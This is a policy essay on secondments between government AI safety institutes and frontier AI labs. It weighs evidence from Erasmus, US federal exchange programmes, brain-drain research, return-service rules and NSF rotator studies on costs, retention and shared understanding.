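The United States already has a law for lending staff to the federal government, the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA) of 1970. An assignment can last up to two years and may be extended for two more. The person can stay on the home organisation's payroll, and the two organisations negotiate how to share the cost. The federal agency may pay all, part or none of the salary. The National Science Foundation uses the law to borrow scientists from universities.

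Frontier developers can't use the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which covers only state and local governments, universities, Native American tribal governments, federally funded research centres and certain nonprofit organisations. Congress passed the act mainly to help state and local governments strengthen their staff, and intended it for partners that shared public purposes with the federal government. Because an agency can reimburse the entire salary, the limits also stop a company from having the government pay its employee while he learns how the agency chooses its suppliers.

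A nonprofit that evaluates AI models could qualify if it met the law's conditions. An American institute might therefore find it easier to borrow an evaluator from such a group than a researcher from a lab, and would have fewer conflicts of interest to manage. Its evaluators might also have worked inside several labs, but they would know less than a lab's own staff about how that lab trains its models.

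### What would count as credit

An Erasmus student can count 30 credits earned in Sweden toward a degree in Italy. Researchers have no equivalent to these credits, but several other things could make a posting worthwhile for them.

Promotion at a lab depends on recent contributions, and someone who spends nine months elsewhere may have no recent lab work to show at the next review. The posting agreement could state that the institute's written assessment counts as a normal review and that the staff member remains eligible for promotion while away. The lab would have to trust the institute's judgement, much as Erasmus universities have to trust each other's exams.

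**Publications** keep their value when a secondee moves between employers, without anyone's approval. AISI offers staff opportunities to publish and work with outside researchers. But a secondee's most interesting finding might be a way around a competitor's safeguards, which she could not publish or even describe to her manager at her own lab. She should have at least one project that she can discuss openly, such as developing a new testing method.

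A short posting is a poor way to get **security clearance**, which is valuable in government work. AISI says the two lower levels of vetting usually require at least two years of recent residence in the UK, and the highest usually requires at least ten. A researcher arriving from San Francisco for nine months would not normally qualify for any of them. She could still come, because some AISI roles don't require vetting, but she might not be able to see the classified threat information that makes a government institute different from a lab. A British researcher could get clearance more easily, but it would help her career afterwards only if her lab did classified work.

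A guaranteed job to return to matters most if the other arrangements fail. Labs reorganise often, and a promise to return someone to "her old team" doesn't help if the team no longer exists. A promise of a job at the same grade and pay would be safer. In exchange, the employer may want her to commit to staying for some time after she returns.

These benefits all depend on the home employer. Even a generous, well-organised host may have little influence over what happens when the researcher gets back. Two American programmes had this problem before anyone had left.

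### An exchange with companies that nobody joined

The US Congress created the Information Technology Exchange Program in 2002 to let federal agencies and private companies lend each other technology staff. It covered companies, which the IPA does not. Postings could last a year and be extended for a second, and each employer would keep paying its own people. Company staff would have to follow federal ethics rules while in government.

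By November 2006 the programme had produced no exchanges. *Information Technology* (2006), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which reports to Congress, found that preparation had taken most of the available time. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, took almost three years to put the detailed regulations into effect. Seven agencies then agreed to take part, but only three had approved plans. Their authority to start exchanges was due to expire in December 2007.

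Only one agency had tried to negotiate a posting. The Department of Homeland Security found a willing company, which dropped out because the law barred it from charging its employee's salary to the government as an indirect cost on its contracts. Agencies could in principle reimburse some of a salary directly, but the company evidently didn't want to give away an employee's time.

GAO found several other reasons for companies to hesitate:

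- The agencies mostly wanted experts in information security, project management and the overall design of computer systems. Companies were short of the same people and didn't want to lend them.
- A company with an employee inside an agency might appear to have an unfair advantage when it bid for a contract there, and the government might then disqualify it.
- Company staff would face many federal ethics rules and might have to disclose their finances.
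- The agencies marketed the programme badly. OPM's recruitment website recorded 23,000 hits, but almost everyone who contacted the agencies through it wanted a permanent government job.

Of these problems, only the salary dispute had ended a negotiation. Officials and industry representatives raised the others when explaining the lack of interest or predicting trouble. Their explanations are still plausible, and most apply at least as strongly to AI labs, which have few spare safety researchers and may want to sell their models to the government. A lab employee with valuable shares would have more to disclose than most technology workers did in 2006.

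Marketing the exchange to companies would be easier, because there are only a few frontier developers and an institute that tests their models already has contacts at them. The director of a similar scheme at the Department of Energy told GAO that personal contact was essential for recruiting companies, yet only two of the seven agencies had approached companies directly.

### A programme with 634 applicants and eight postings

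A later American programme involved only government agencies. In 2022 Congress created the Federal Rotational Cyber Workforce Program, which let cybersecurity staff in one federal agency work at another for 6 to 12 months and then bring their new skills back. According to GAO's *Cyber Workforce* (2026), 634 people applied for at least 106 advertised posts across 13 agencies, but only eight of them went.

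Only one post in thirteen was filled, even though there were about six applicants for every post. OPM reported in October 2024 that the two main reasons were that too few applicants were eligible and that managers at the home agencies did not support the programme. Managers can't have blocked all 626 applicants who did not get a post, because some were contractors, who were not allowed to take part. Secrecy from industry, shares and the gap between public and private pay can't explain the result either, because everyone involved worked for the government.

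A manager might understandably object to a posting because she loses a skilled employee for up to a year, still has the same work to do, and may struggle to hire a temporary replacement with the right clearance. The benefit comes later, if the employee returns with new skills, and it may go to somebody else if he stays at the other agency or she has changed jobs by then. The government as a whole may gain from the posting even though the manager who has to approve it loses.

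OPM recommended encouraging agency leaders to approve participation in the programme and advertising jobs with lower requirements, but it didn't act on either recommendation. It advertised no posts in 2025 and planned none for 2026. The law that created the programme expires in June 2027.

Erasmus treats the home institution better. The European Commission pays universities €400 for each of the first 100 participants and €230 for each one after that, towards the cost of organising exchanges. A university with 300 participants receives €86,000. Its past performance, including how many people it has sent, also affects the size of its next grant. A university can also spare a student for a term far more easily than a safeguards team can spare a researcher.

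For AI researchers, €400 would hardly cover the time needed to negotiate the agreement. A manager at a lab or institute would need either money for a temporary replacement or a visiting researcher who arrives at about the same time as the employee leaves. The visitor would need a few weeks to learn the job and could not do all of it, because of the limits on what outsiders may see. But the manager would still have someone to do part of the absent employee's work, which none of the 13 federal agencies seems to have offered.

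## Do people come back, and can they be made to?

A manager who lends out an evaluator for nine months wants her to come back and then stay for a while. Erasmus students have a degree to finish at home, so economists who study the programme have mostly asked whether the students move abroad again later. Former exchange students move abroad more often than other graduates, and two studies suggest that the exchange is part of the reason.

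### A natural experiment at German universities

*Studying Abroad and the Effect on International Labour Market Mobility* (Parey and Waldinger, 2009) used surveys of people who graduated from German universities between 1989 and 2005. Among those who had studied abroad, 10.2% were later working abroad, compared with 2.7% of the others. Adjusting for differences such as age, subject and university left a gap of about 6.5 percentage points.

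Studying abroad may not have caused that gap. A student who applies for a year in Lyon may already want to live in France, and might have moved there after graduating even if she had spent the year in Cologne. Parey and Waldinger needed something that sent some students abroad and kept similar ones at home, for reasons unrelated to the students' plans.

German university departments joined Erasmus at different times after 1987, often because one active professor happened to know colleagues at a foreign university. Munich has two large universities of similar quality, and a subject could have Erasmus places at one before the other. How easily a student could go abroad therefore depended partly on whom her professors knew. Economists call this a natural experiment, because events outside their control divide people almost as a lottery would.

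Parey and Waldinger compared students before and after each department joined, while allowing for lasting differences between universities and subjects and for the general rise in travel. When a department joined, the share of its students who studied abroad rose by about 2.5 percentage points. The share who later worked abroad rose by about 0.6 points. In a group of 1,000 students, that makes 25 more exchange students and six more graduates working abroad. If the six are all among the 25, the effect of studying abroad is:

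6 ÷ 25 = 0.24, or 24 percentage points

The calculation assumes that Erasmus changed students' later careers only by sending them abroad. If the departments that joined were also improving their teaching or finding graduates jobs in other countries, some of the six might never have been on an exchange. Two findings make this somewhat less likely. Joining Erasmus increased study in other European countries but not in the United States or elsewhere, whereas a wider international push would probably have increased both. Students who had started too early to benefit also showed no increase.

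The economists' headline figure is about 15 points, but other ways of measuring the spread of Erasmus gave lower results. The effect was 12 points when they used the number of places per student in each department. It was between 13 and 15 when they used the supply of places in a student's subject across Germany, so that her choice of university could not affect the result.

### What 15 points means, and for whom

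Suppose 100 students go abroad who would have stayed home without Erasmus. An effect of 15 points means that about 15 more of them will be working abroad in the first few years after graduation than if they had never gone. The surveys recorded where people worked about one year and five years after graduating. Some of those working abroad may since have returned to Germany, so the effect is not an estimate of permanent emigration.

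The estimate also covers only students who went abroad because an Erasmus place became available. They may have had more to learn from the experience than students who would have gone anyway. The effect appeared largest, at 34 points, among students who depended heavily on government aid and whose parents had less education, but that group was only 7% of the sample and its result is very imprecise.

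The main estimate is uncertain too. Given sampling error alone, the 12-point version could be anywhere from about 3 to 21 points. Only about 10% of all former exchange students in the sample were working abroad, so for the effect to be 15 points, students who studied abroad because of Erasmus must have gone on to work abroad much more often than exchange students in general. That is possible, particularly because working abroad became more common in the later years of the study. But the difference between the headline result and the simple 6.5-point gap could also be partly chance, so the lower figures deserve some weight.

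Parey and Waldinger found that people often went back to the country where they had studied. Among 2005 graduates who had studied in France and later worked abroad, half were working in France. The share was 48% for Spain and 46% for Britain and Ireland, although the numbers were small. In a later summary, *Studying abroad and international labour market mobility* (2011), the two economists suggested that contacts and language skills were important. Partners may be important too. Among 1997 graduates who had worked abroad, 19% of the former exchange students gave a partner as a reason for doing so, compared with 10% of the others.

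An evaluator posted to a lab gains contacts there, though she doesn't usually need a new language. If she later leaves the institute, the lab is an obvious place to go, because she knows its systems and the people who would interview her.

### Dutch applicants just above and below the line

A Dutch scholarship for outstanding graduates offered up to €18,151 for a year of study or research abroad. Each year a committee ranked the applicants and awarded it to about 40 of them. Applicants just above and just below the cut-off were probably very similar, so comparing them is almost like comparing the winners and losers of a lottery. Oosterbeek and Webbink, in *Assessing the returns to studying abroad*, surveyed people who had applied between 1997 and 2002.

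Among the 113 people ranked within about 20 places of the cut-off, 41% of the winners were living abroad at the end of 2004, compared with 8% of the unsuccessful applicants. Many unsuccessful applicants had found other funding and gone abroad anyway, so the study mainly compares longer stays with shorter ones. Near the cut-off, the winners had spent an average of 15 months studying abroad and the others nine.

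Oosterbeek and Webbink estimated that the scholarship added seven to nine months of study abroad, which raised the chance of living abroad later by 30 to 39 percentage points. They estimated the effect of a full year at 51 to 54 points. The published article, *Does studying abroad induce a brain drain?* (2011), also found that studying abroad raised this chance.

Other economists quote different figures for the Dutch result. David McKenzie puts it at 30 points in the World Bank's *The impact of studying abroad*, while IZA World of Labor's *University study abroad and graduates’ employability* gives about 50. The two figures probably refer to different lengths of stay. Voin and Gérard (2013), in *A Contribution to The Study of Global Competition for Talent*, report the effect as four to five points for each extra month, which would be 48 to 60 over a year.

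The Dutch study has a stronger comparison than most but far fewer people than the German one. Only about half the applicants answered the survey, and winners were 19 percentage points more likely to answer than unsuccessful applicants of the same sex and year. Unsuccessful applicants who had emigrated may have been especially hard to find, which would make the scholarship's effect look too large. Among applicants closest to the cut-off, the scholarship was a fairly weak predictor of time abroad, which can distort the study's results.

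The two studies also concern people at different stages of life. The Germans had to come back and finish their degrees before they could take a job abroad, whereas the Dutch had already graduated and could stay on after their year abroad. This could explain part of the difference in results, although the Dutch applicants were also unusually talented and already had definite plans to leave. A researcher on secondment falls in between, since she has a job to go back to but can resign from it.

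### Later estimates

Later studies differ on the size of the effect. Voin and Gérard surveyed Belgian graduates and found that studying abroad raised the chance of an international career by 9 to 12.5 percentage points, less than the German headline figure. Erasmus had no larger effect than other exchanges or internships abroad. The Belgian study did not use a natural experiment, however, so the graduates' taste for travel could have affected the result. An Italian study that used a similar method to the German one did not find a smaller effect. Its estimate was 18 to 24 points, according to IZA World of Labor.

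IZA World of Labor also describes a comparison of European graduates in which those who had spent 12 months abroad were more than twice as likely to work in a foreign country within five years as those who had spent three months. People who choose a longer stay may already be keener to leave, but the Dutch results point the same way. An institute that worries about losing staff could therefore start with three-month postings, which would give evaluators less time to become attached to the lab but also to learn how it works.

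### When leaving helps the people left behind

The usual argument about brain drain is that a country pays to train a doctor, who then leaves to treat patients in a richer country. *Brain drain or brain gain?*, a review in *Science* by Batista, Han and colleagues (2025), reports that about a third of the doctors trained in Ghana have emigrated. A public institute has a similar complaint when it teaches someone to test advanced models and a lab then hires her.

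One of economists' replies to this argument is that the chance of a well-paid job abroad may persuade more people to train, many of whom will never leave. Between 2000 and 2006, when the United States gave more visas to foreign nurses, 26,835 nurses left the Philippines for America, but 113,775 people there qualified as nurses, so the country ended up with 86,940 more nurses.

Some emigrants come home with new skills. Batista and colleagues cite a study in which the return of an African scientist trained in the United States led to a 12% increase in research output among colleagues who had never left. Others help from abroad, as when engineers who had left India, China, Israel and Taiwan supplied money, knowledge and contacts that helped build those countries' technology industries.

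But emigration does cause losses. After workers in the newer EU member states of eastern Europe gained the right to work further west, graduates left, and productivity at home fell by 6% while labour costs rose by 7%. These effects faded as companies adjusted. Researchers in the new member states also had fewer joint projects with foreign colleagues after people with international connections moved away.

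Public institutes can expect only some of the benefits. The number of Filipino nurses grew because private colleges could expand their courses quickly, whereas an experienced evaluator may need years of practice on models that few people can test. Still, a reputation for leading to good jobs could attract more young researchers to an institute, and some would stay. An evaluator who leaves for a lab can probably do less for her old institute than an emigrant engineer can do for his home country. She owes confidentiality to both employers, and she can't freely advise the people who now test her company's models.

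A country can lose some of its most talented graduates and still gain scientists overall. Delta's *Do the Netherlands suffer from a ‘brain drain’?* reports research by the Rathenau Institute showing that more scientists moved to the Netherlands than left it over fifteen years.

### Ten people in each direction

Imagine that a public institute sends ten evaluators a year to the labs, and the labs send ten researchers to the institute. The institute's net loss is:

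net loss = (people sent × extra chance of leaving) − (people received × extra chance of joining)

The extra chance is only the increase that the posting causes, since some people would have changed employer anyway. If a posting raises the chance of a permanent move by 15 percentage points in both directions, the institute loses 1.5 people a year and gains 1.5, so its net loss is zero.

Now suppose the increase is 25 points for evaluators who go to a lab and only 5 for lab researchers who go to the institute. The institute loses 2.5 people and gains 0.5 each year, so it is down two people a year, or ten after five years. The labs would have to send 50 researchers a year to make up for the ten people the institute sends, which seems very unlikely. Losing two people a year is unpleasant but manageable for an institute with 100 technical staff, while an institute with a dozen staff could not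 send ten people at all.

Headcounts can mislead, because the person who leaves may be the only one who knows how to run a particular test, and the new arrival may be good at something else.

These percentages are invented. **The Erasmus estimate does not transfer to AI staff.** It describes students who had no careers yet, moved mostly between countries with similar wages, and had host universities that were not trying to hire them. An evaluator has a profession and perhaps a family, and a job at a lab's London office might not require her to move house. Labs pay more, so a posting could plausibly draw evaluators to them more strongly than the estimate suggests. But people who test frontier models already know what labs are like and may hear from recruiters every month, so a posting might barely change their plans.

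An institute could measure an exchange's effect by choosing at random among equally suitable applicants and checking a few years later where all of them worked. Suppose 20% of those not chosen eventually left for a lab, and a posting raised this to 35%. A study would need roughly 140 people in each group to detect the difference reliably. At ten postings a year, filling the posted group would take 14 years. Until then, the institute would have to rely on a handful of departures and what people said when they resigned.

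### Sending scholars home

Some governments require exchange visitors to go home afterwards. The Fulbright programme brings foreign graduates to American universities with US government support. Unless they obtain a waiver, many of them must then spend two years in their home country before they can get permanent residence in the United States or the main visas for skilled workers. The same rule covers certain other exchange visitors, including some whose own governments paid for them.

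Scholars who don't go home therefore lose the chance of an American career, at least for a while, but the visa rule doesn't stop them from taking a job in Canada. McKenzie also mentions a loophole, that working for the World Bank or another international organisation apparently counts as going home.

Return rules seem to bring some people back. McKenzie and John Gibson studied highly skilled people from Papua New Guinea, many of whom appeared to have come back from Australia because of a two-year return requirement. Few of them had left again. Two years may be long enough to find a house, a partner and a good job, any of which would give people a reason to stay after the obligation ends.

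Returning home can hurt a scholar's career, and scholars can easily become less known elsewhere even as they become better known at home. McKenzie describes a study by Kahn and MacGarvie in which Fulbright scientists and engineers had fewer high-impact publications and citations than similar foreign students, particularly if they came from the poorest countries. Batista and colleagues report a benefit for the home country, where other researchers cited returning Fulbright fellows 90% more than a comparison group.

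McKenzie doubts that the study of Fulbright careers compared similar people. People who already want to go home are more likely to accept a scholarship that requires it, and may care less about an international career. An AI exchange with a strict return rule would probably attract similar people, so nearly all of them might return even if the rule had no effect on their decisions.

The EU takes a gentler approach with its Marie Skłodowska-Curie global fellowships for researchers who have a doctorate. A fellow spends one to two years at an institution outside Europe, then a compulsory year at a European one. The European institution employs her throughout, and the grant covers the final year. If she doesn't return, she gives up a year of funded research. A public institute could copy this by promising each returning evaluator a paid year and a budget for a project that uses what she learned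 at the lab. She could still leave afterwards, but her colleagues would have had a year to learn from her.

### What American officials owe

The closest precedents for AI evaluators are US government schemes that send officials to private companies. Most require the official to work for the government for a set time afterwards. The table uses details from *Trading Places*, a report by the Partnership for Public Service, an American nonprofit that promotes better government.

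| Scheme | What the official owes afterwards | Penalty for breaking the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Information Technology Exchange Program, 2002–2007 | Service equal to the length of the posting | All expenses of the posting |
| Intelligence agencies' exchange, from 2019 | Service equal to the length of the posting | Expenses other than salary and benefits |
| Defense Department exchange, from 2016 | Service for twice the length of the posting | All expenses of the posting |
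| Homeland Security's Exemplar Program, from 2016 | Service for three times the length of the posting | All or some of the costs |
| Veterans Affairs fellowship, from 2017 | Two years of service after a one-year posting | Set in each agreement |
| President's Executive Exchange Program, 1969–1991 | No private-sector job for three years | Moving and educational costs |

After a six-month posting, an official would owe six months of service under the intelligence agencies' rule, a year under the Defense Department's and 18 months under Homeland Security's. Longer postings require more service, which makes sense if they make people more likely to leave.

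Under Department of Defense rules, as its officials summarised them in May 2025, an employee returns to the same or a similar job. She keeps her government pay during the posting, which normally lasts three months to two years. After two years at a company she owes four years of service, which she may, with approval, complete elsewhere in the federal government. If she breaks the agreement, she is liable for all the expenses of the posting, unless the Secretary of Defense accepts that she had a good reason.

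It is hard to know how well these rules retain people, because officials who plan to resign soon may never apply, and those who finish their service might have stayed without any rule. The Information Technology Exchange Program provides no evidence, since it had produced no postings by late 2006.

The President's Executive Exchange Program had a three-year ban on private-sector jobs, which resembles the cooling-off rules meant to stop officials from doing favours for a future employer. An official who broke the ban had to repay only moving and educational costs, even though it sounds the strictest of all the rules.

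### Could a lab simply pay?

A lab could easily afford most of these penalties. Suppose a public institute pays an evaluator £120,000 a year and sends her to a lab for nine months. The posting costs the institute £120,000, with £90,000 going to her salary and £30,000 to a flat and flights. The lab then offers her a permanent job at £300,000 a year.

If the penalty includes all costs, even her salary, she owes £120,000. The lab could pay that as a signing bonus. If it didn't, she could repay the debt in eight months from her raise of £180,000 a year, before tax. Under a rule like the intelligence agencies', which leaves out salary and benefits, she would owe £30,000 and could repay it in two months.

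A much larger penalty would make more people return, but it would also put off good applicants. Few evaluators would accept a posting if a change of plans could cost them £500,000, and those with children or little savings would be the first to decline. A lab could still pay the penalty for someone it wanted badly enough, so the penalty would mostly restrain people whom no company was willing to buy out.

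The agreement should therefore bind the lab as well as the evaluator. For example, each lab could promise the institute not to hire a returning evaluator for 18 months, and lose its place in the exchange for several years if it broke that promise. A lab that values the exchange might care more about losing its place than about £120,000. Every participating lab would need to make the same promise, or an evaluator posted to Anthropic could go straight to OpenAI. Each should sign separately with the institute, because companies that agree among themselves not to hire certain people can breach competition law. Even then, a company outside the exchange could hire the evaluator.

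A promise like this mostly delays departures. In the example where postings cause 2.5 extra departures a year, the institute would gain 3.75 years of work for every ten people it sends if each of those who leave stayed 18 months longer. It could use that time to train successors. But an evaluator may spend those 18 months wanting to be somewhere else, and her manager might prefer to let her go early.

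A service obligation also requires a contract long enough to cover it. The senior specialists that AISI appointed in 2025 have 24-month contracts. If one of them went on a posting to a lab after six months and came back nine months later, she would have nine months left on her contract. Under a rule requiring twice the length of the posting in return, she would owe 18 months, so AISI would have to extend her contract by nine months before she left.

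## Does time on the other side build shared understanding?

Keeping a returning evaluator for another 18 months is worthwhile only if she has learned something her colleagues don't know. Supporters of exchanges often also want each side to understand the other, which can mean knowing how it works, trusting it or agreeing with it.

An evaluator who has spent nine months with a lab's safeguards team probably knows how the team decides that a safeguard is good enough. She may also trust her former teammates enough to believe them if they told her they had fixed a problem. And she may have come to agree with them that the remaining risk is acceptable. Any of these can be true without the others. For example, a tax inspector can know exactly how a company moves its profits abroad without trusting its accountants or approving of what they do.

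A public institute needs its evaluators to have the knowledge that an exchange can provide. Earned trust also helps, because evaluators can spend less time checking routine answers. But governments set up the institutes to avoid having to take a company's word. Agreement with a lab may do harm, since an evaluator who has adopted the lab's idea of acceptable risk might stop looking for problems the lab has decided to accept.

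Research on Erasmus students is mostly about something close to agreement, and research on scientists lent to an American funding agency is about knowledge. There is much less evidence about trust.

### Does Erasmus make students feel more European?

Some of the officials who set up Erasmus hoped it would produce graduates who supported European integration, and former Erasmus students are keener on Europe than other students. For *Student mobility and European Identity* (2012), the political scientist Kristine Mitchell surveyed 1,041 former Erasmus students and 970 students who had never studied abroad. Of the Erasmus students, 44% often thought of themselves as European, compared with 33% of the others, and 73% had a favourable view of the EU, compared with 57%.

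Mitchell acknowledged that students who already like Europe may be more likely to apply, and that universities may prefer applicants with a European outlook. To find out whether going abroad changes students' opinions, a researcher has to ask the same students the same questions before they leave and after they return. The researcher also has to survey students who stay at home, to see how much opinions would have shifted anyway.

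Wilson (2011), in *What Should we Expect of 'Erasmus Generations'?*, surveyed 99 Erasmus students and 145 who stayed at home, a few months before the exchange and again a few months after it. The questions about Europe were part of a longer political survey, so that students would not guess which answers the researcher expected. On a five-point scale from a purely national identity to a purely European one, the Erasmus students scored 0.39 points higher than the others before they left and 0.40 points higher after they came back. Anyone who had surveyed them only afterwards might have credited Erasmus with the whole gap. The groups also did not diverge in their attachment to Europe, their support for political union or their preference for pro-European parties.

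Sigalas (2010), in *Cross-border mobility and European identity*, also found that students' European identity did not generally strengthen, and in some respects weakened. He followed 161 British students who went to continental Europe and 241 continental students who came to Britain, but his comparison group was only 60 British students who stayed at home. Wilson pointed out that many of the travellers were already abroad when they completed the first questionnaire, so some may have changed their minds before Sigalas began measuring.

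Theresa Kuhn proposed in 2012 that a ceiling effect explains such results. Most university students already think of themselves as European, so a term abroad has little left to change.

Mitchell then ran a larger before-and-after study, *Rethinking the ‘Erasmus Effect’ on European Identity*, which compared 1,435 Erasmus students with 294 who stayed at home. The students came from 28 universities in six countries. She asked how attached they felt to Europe, how close they felt to other Europeans and how proud they were of being European, and combined the answers into a score from 0 to 6. The table shows her results for 2012–13 below Wilson's identity scores for 2007–08.

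| Students | Scale | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Went abroad, 2007–08 | 1 to 5 | 2.43 | 2.40 | −0.03 |
| Stayed at home, 2007–08 | 1 to 5 | 2.04 | 2.00 | −0.04 |
| Went abroad, 2012–13 | 0 to 6 | 3.79 | 3.91 | +0.12 |
| Stayed at home, 2012–13 | 0 to 6 | 3.78 | 3.21 | −0.57 |

Mitchell's two groups, Erasmus students and students who stayed at home, started at the same level of attachment to Europe and were 0.70 points apart about six months later. But more than four-fifths of that gap came from a fall in the scores of the students who stayed at home. The Erasmus students' scores rose by only 0.12 points, which is small compared with the ordinary differences between students.

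The size of the effect therefore depends on why the other students became less attached. The second survey took place in April 2013, during the eurozone's debt crisis. If bad news was turning students against Europe, going abroad may have protected the Erasmus students from the same decline, and the whole gap could be an effect of the exchange. But Mitchell recruited some of the stay-at-home students through student organisations and university web pages, and only 261 stay-at-home students gave usable answers to both surveys. If they were unusual, their decline may be a poor guide to how the Erasmus students would have felt had they stayed home.

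Wilson's study was probably large enough to detect a gap as wide as Mitchell's, but too small to detect a rise of 0.12. Some of the remaining disagreement may be due to Britain, because every exchange student in the studies by Wilson and Sigalas either came from a British university or went to one. In Mitchell's study, British students became slightly less attached to Europe during their exchange, and so did students of all nationalities who went to Britain.

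Mitchell's results also fit part of Kuhn's argument, since about 90% of the Erasmus students thought of themselves as European at least sometimes before they left. But of the 149 who never did, 100 had begun to by the second survey. People who give the lowest possible answer can only move up, so a few might have changed their answer without going abroad. Among those who stayed home, though, the share who never felt European rose from 11% to 14%.

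Stoeckel (2016) later surveyed 1,200 German Erasmus students before they left, after they returned and again six months later, according to LSE (2016). Those who began with a weak European identity changed most, and the change lasted after they came home. This supports the idea that exchanges have most effect on people who are unconvinced at the start. Erasmus probably makes some students feel a little more European, but much of the difference between former Erasmus students and their classmates may have existed before the exchange.

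An AI exchange would have the same selection problem. Evaluators who apply to work at a lab may already think well of labs, and researchers who volunteer for a government institute may already favour outside testing. If they come back with friendly opinions of their hosts, the posting may not be the cause.

### Learning about people without joining them

Students can learn a lot about a host country without identifying much more with Europe. *Does ERASMUS student mobility promote a European identity?* (Sigalas, 2009), an earlier paper, reports that Erasmus students improved their languages and learned more about other European countries, but did not come to see themselves as more European or feel prouder of being European. In Mitchell's larger study, students' ratings of their own knowledge of the host country rose by an average of 0.8 points on a scale from 0 to 6, while their identification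 with Europe rose by about 0.1. After Mitchell allowed for other differences, the students who had learned most about the host country were not clearly more likely to identify with Europe.

This is mildly encouraging for public institutes, which want evaluators to come back from a lab with new knowledge and their own judgement. But a French student in Sweden can feel more European without adopting any Swedish opinions. The closest equivalent in AI might be an evaluator and a lab researcher who come to see themselves as members of one profession with common standards. They could still disagree about whether a particular model was safe enough to release.

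Whom people spend time with also matters. In Mitchell's first survey, 78% of Erasmus students had mixed mainly with foreigners from other countries, and only 10% with people from the host country. Stoeckel found that contact with other international students did more for European identity than contact with hosts. Mixing with other visitors therefore suits a programme meant to build European identity, but it wouldn't help an evaluator sent to learn about a company. If the lab puts her in a separate office with three other visitors, she may get to know them well but learn very little about how its staff work.

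*'Nobody falls in love with a Common Market'*, a post on the blog of the academic association UACES, argues that contact across borders can also provoke a backlash among people who take no part in it. If an evaluator comes back praising her friends at the lab, her colleagues may trust her less. She would then have trouble passing on even the useful things she had learned.

### What borrowed scientists taught their colleagues

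The closest evidence on secondments comes from the US National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds scientific research outside medicine. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, it borrows university scientists, usually for one or two years. These "rotators" organise expert reviews of grant proposals, chair panels and help decide who gets money. They made up 28% of the agency's scientific workforce in 2016.

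In *Learning by Seconding*, Kolympiris, Hoenen and Klein asked whether a rotator's colleagues won more NSF money after the rotator came home. Departments with rotators might be good at winning grants anyway, so the researchers compared these colleagues with similar scientists elsewhere. They first found departments in the same field that had no rotator but were similar in size and citation record, then chose scientists there who resembled the rotator's colleagues.

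Suppose a biochemistry department in Iowa had a rotator and a very similar department in Missouri didn't. The researchers would compare an Iowa biochemist only with similar biochemists in Missouri. If they found none, they would leave the Iowa biochemist out.

They also compared the five years before each rotator left with the five years after the rotator returned. The main analysis included only scientists who had won no NSF money in the earlier period. Afterwards, the rotators' colleagues raised an average of $201,505 each, while the matched scientists raised $69,169. As both groups had started from zero, the extra gain was:

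$201,505 − $69,169 = $132,336

The researchers' statistical model gave a similar figure of $138,367. The gain was about $13,000 larger for each additional year the rotator had worked at the university before leaving. It was also larger after longer postings and for colleagues who studied similar topics. But the researchers could find enough information about colleagues for only 37 rotators' departments, and matching can't account for everything that makes a scientist likely to win a grant.

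A sceptic might suspect that NSF officials were doing favours for a former colleague's department. Kolympiris and colleagues looked for signs of this in several ways:

- Some rotators moved to a different university after leaving the NSF. A comparison of their old and new colleagues gave no evidence of political influence or bias.
- If officials had funded weak proposals as a favour, the research should have been less successful. For grants awarded in 2009, the colleagues' projects led to about as many publications and citations as other scientists' projects.
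- None of the colleagues' successful proposals included the rotator as a partner, so they had not simply attached a well-connected name to their applications.

The researchers also interviewed ten rotators and 15 of their colleagues. The rotators described giving practical help, such as pointing people to programmes they had overlooked, explaining what reviewers wanted and going through the comments on rejected proposals. Six of the ten colleagues who had previously won no NSF money said the rotator had given them valuable help. The five who already had grants said they hadn't needed much.

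Knowledge is therefore a better explanation than favouritism, though the tests don't rule out favouritism. The larger gains for people who had worked with the rotator for many years fit either explanation, since a rotator might both advise an old friend and put in a good word for him. The NSF keeps individual rejected applications private, so the researchers could not directly check whether colleagues had written better proposals or just more of them.

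### How long the knowledge lasts

New staff gained even more. Hoenen and Kolympiris, in *The value of insiders as mentors*, studied 210 people who took their first job as an assistant professor in a department with a rotator. They used three comparison groups, each meant to deal with a different objection:

| Comparison group | Number of people | What it helps to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| New professors in the same departments who did not overlap with the returned rotator | 25 | The department was better at winning grants |
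| New professors elsewhere who had the same doctoral supervisor | 104 | The rotator's department had hired better-trained people |
| New professors in similar departments at the same university | 60 | The university gave more help with applications |

Having a rotator in the department brought a new professor about $200,000 more in NSF money over two years, nearly half an average first grant. The first group is small, but the other two also showed gains. New professors raised more if their rotator seemed especially helpful, judging by the thanks in dissertations by the rotator's former students, which again suggests that advice made the difference.

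After two years the benefit largely disappeared. Some of the new professors were probably too busy with the grants they had won to apply for more. The rotators' knowledge also seems to have gone out of date as the agency's priorities changed. In the year after they arrived, people who joined a department the year its rotator returned raised about $130,000, while those who joined one year later raised about $70,000.

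A frontier developer may change its methods faster than a funding agency changes its priorities, which strengthens the case for regular postings. An institute should also ask each returning evaluator to teach colleagues, especially new staff, straight away.

### Who gained from the loan

**Both rotator studies found a gain for the sender.** After a university lent a scientist to the NSF, that scientist's colleagues at home won more money. Neither study measured whether borrowing scientists improved the NSF's decisions. It may well have, since rotators are meant to bring new ideas and current knowledge of their fields.

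An institute that wants to understand AI labs should send some of its own evaluators to them. If it only hosts lab researchers, it gets their work and advice for nine months, and then they take what they have learned about the institute back to their labs. Many of Britain's existing schemes bring outsiders into government, and on this evidence the outsiders' employers may learn more about government than government learns about them.

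Part of what the rotators taught was how to win the approval of the organisation they had worked for. That is harmless if it helps a good scientist explain a good idea. But a lab could use similar knowledge to do well in an institute's tests without making its model any safer, so the institute would have to limit what a visiting researcher could take home about the tests' contents.

The rotators whom Kolympiris and colleagues interviewed said that the posting had mostly set back their own research, at least for a while. A lab or institute that wants to learn from a returning employee should therefore count teaching colleagues as part of her work.

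### What participants remember

Participants in American exchanges between government and companies describe benefits on both sides. Milo Quiroz, a manager in the veterans' health service in Salt Lake City, spent half of each week for a year at the university hospital across the street. He told the Partnership for Public Service that he had helped the hospital improve its nursing management and patient referrals. He later worked with the hospital on a plan to provide free childcare for veterans attending appointments.

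In the other direction, an executive from the Walt Disney Company advised US Customs and Border Protection on airport queues. The agency introduced clearer signs, videos and clocks showing how long passengers would have to wait. Disney's long experience with queues helped the host agency, a kind of benefit the rotator studies did not measure.

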